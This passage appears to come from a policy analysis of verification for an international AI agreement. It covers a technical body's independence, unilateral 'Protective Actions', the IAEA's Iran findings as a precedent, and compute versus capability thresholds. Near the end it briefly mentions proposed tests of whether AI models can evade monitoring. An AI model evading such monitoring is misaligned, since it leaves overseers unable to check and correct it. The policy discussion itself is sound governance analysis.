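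The technical body would do badly on the four tests of independence when it assessed either of the two states that matter most. Each state would have a say over the body's staff and budget. An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's consensus, so the suspected state could block it, and the inspected state would also have to approve the individual inspectors. The body would do better on evidence, because it would have to share everything it learned with both governments, and neither could hide the staff's findings from the other.

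The drafters would reply that the United States and China will not accept anything stricter, and that neither would trust an international body's findings about the other. Each would run its own verification and draw its own conclusions. The major nuclear treaties of the Cold War worked this way, and it may be enough for two rivals with good intelligence services. It offers much less to the other members, who would see only what the two powers chose to share.

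Any member with credible evidence of a serious breach could take "Protective Actions", up to sabotage and military strikes on data centres, without waiting for a formal finding. It should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, and the executive council would review its action afterwards. A state could therefore make the finding, decide on the penalty and carry it out before anyone else had judged the evidence. M in the compliance inequality would be enormous, but other states would have reason to doubt that the penalty would fall only on states that had broken the agreement.

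### The IAEA's finding against Iran

The IAEA separates these roles more clearly. Its inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the board. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). The resolution relied on the director general's account of Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material, and Iran could dispute the finding but not stop it.

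Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. These dates come from a later report by the director general, published by Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. UN sanctions returned later that month under a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal that kept Russia and China from vetoing their return. In November the board passed another resolution, demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

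A second war began in February 2026. That September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger opposed the referral, and China and Russia can veto any new penalty in the Council. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" that had damaged confidence in the agency's independence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By mid-November inspectors had visited only the power plant at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments were accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

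Iran became less open after the finding, but the bombing started within a day, so nobody can tell what effect the finding would have had by itself. Neither exposure nor severe material sanctions have restored access. The November resolution also suggests that public pressure can somewhat reduce a state's cooperation with an assessor when the state believes it has little left to lose.

An assessor of compute could use the wording of the agency's latest report on Iran. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the level needed for a bomb. The agency reported that it could not conclude that no material had been diverted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It has not accused Iran of turning the uranium into weapons. An assessor of compute would often find unexplained chip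 time but have no proof of a forbidden run. It should be able to publish "unable to verify" as a finding, and the agreement should state in advance what happens when it does. Otherwise a state that keeps inspectors out will look better than one that lets them in and is caught breaking the agreement.

Iran's experience may also make governments reluctant to list their data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips in declared facilities can deter cheating by making the chips "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence", but a government might refuse to file the coordinates for the same reason. It could more safely report its total number of chips and let inspectors choose a few sites to visit, though this would make hidden sites harder to find.

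### Counting compute or measuring capability

A state could truthfully report every training run above a compute threshold and still have a dangerous model that nobody else knew about, if that model needed less compute. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argues in ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that this is already a problem, because much of the recent progress comes from better algorithms and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models. McCandlish adds that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California but has favoured 10²⁵ since June 2026. It believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change would probably affect its own models more than theirs.

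Even the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations may become too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take less than 8 × 10²⁴ in two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate, that the compute needed falls to about a sixth each year. An equally capable model would then fall below the threshold in about 13 months.

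Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold, because a fixed one covers more models as developers buy more chips. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either keep raising it or cope with a large number of models. A single threshold can therefore miss an efficient dangerous model while still requiring the assessor to review hundreds of harmless ones.

Capability thresholds avoid this because they are based on what a model can do, such as hacking a network or speeding up AI research. Ho and colleagues have shown how to combine many tests into one scale for comparing models that never took the same test. Kaplan used a version of that scale to examine a rival proposal from OpenAI, whose chief scientist wants developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to reason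 and follow instructions.

ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 for capability, while o3 had a higher, and so worse, loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first, because loss does not reflect the later training that made o3 so capable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that loss depends on the data and on how a developer divides text into pieces, so different companies' figures are hard to compare. A count of operations can at least include every stage of training.

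The main argument for measuring compute is that two honest people can count it and get about the same answer. Capability scores depend much more on the tester, as the joint government tests showed. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute, so ending a test early is another way to make a model look weaker. Developers also know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what the resulting model will be able to do, so a capability threshold may only reveal a breach once the dangerous model exists.

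These arguments favour using compute to decide which models need attention and capability tests to decide what happens to them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this division, with notification first and closer scrutiny afterwards. Kaplan would add tests of whether models can evade monitoring, auditors based inside companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build the next one. The most practical duty for an assessor to check is probably for each government to report every training run above the threshold and show that someone tested the resulting model. The assessor could check both without deciding how dangerous the model is.

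Someone would still have to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could block that approval.
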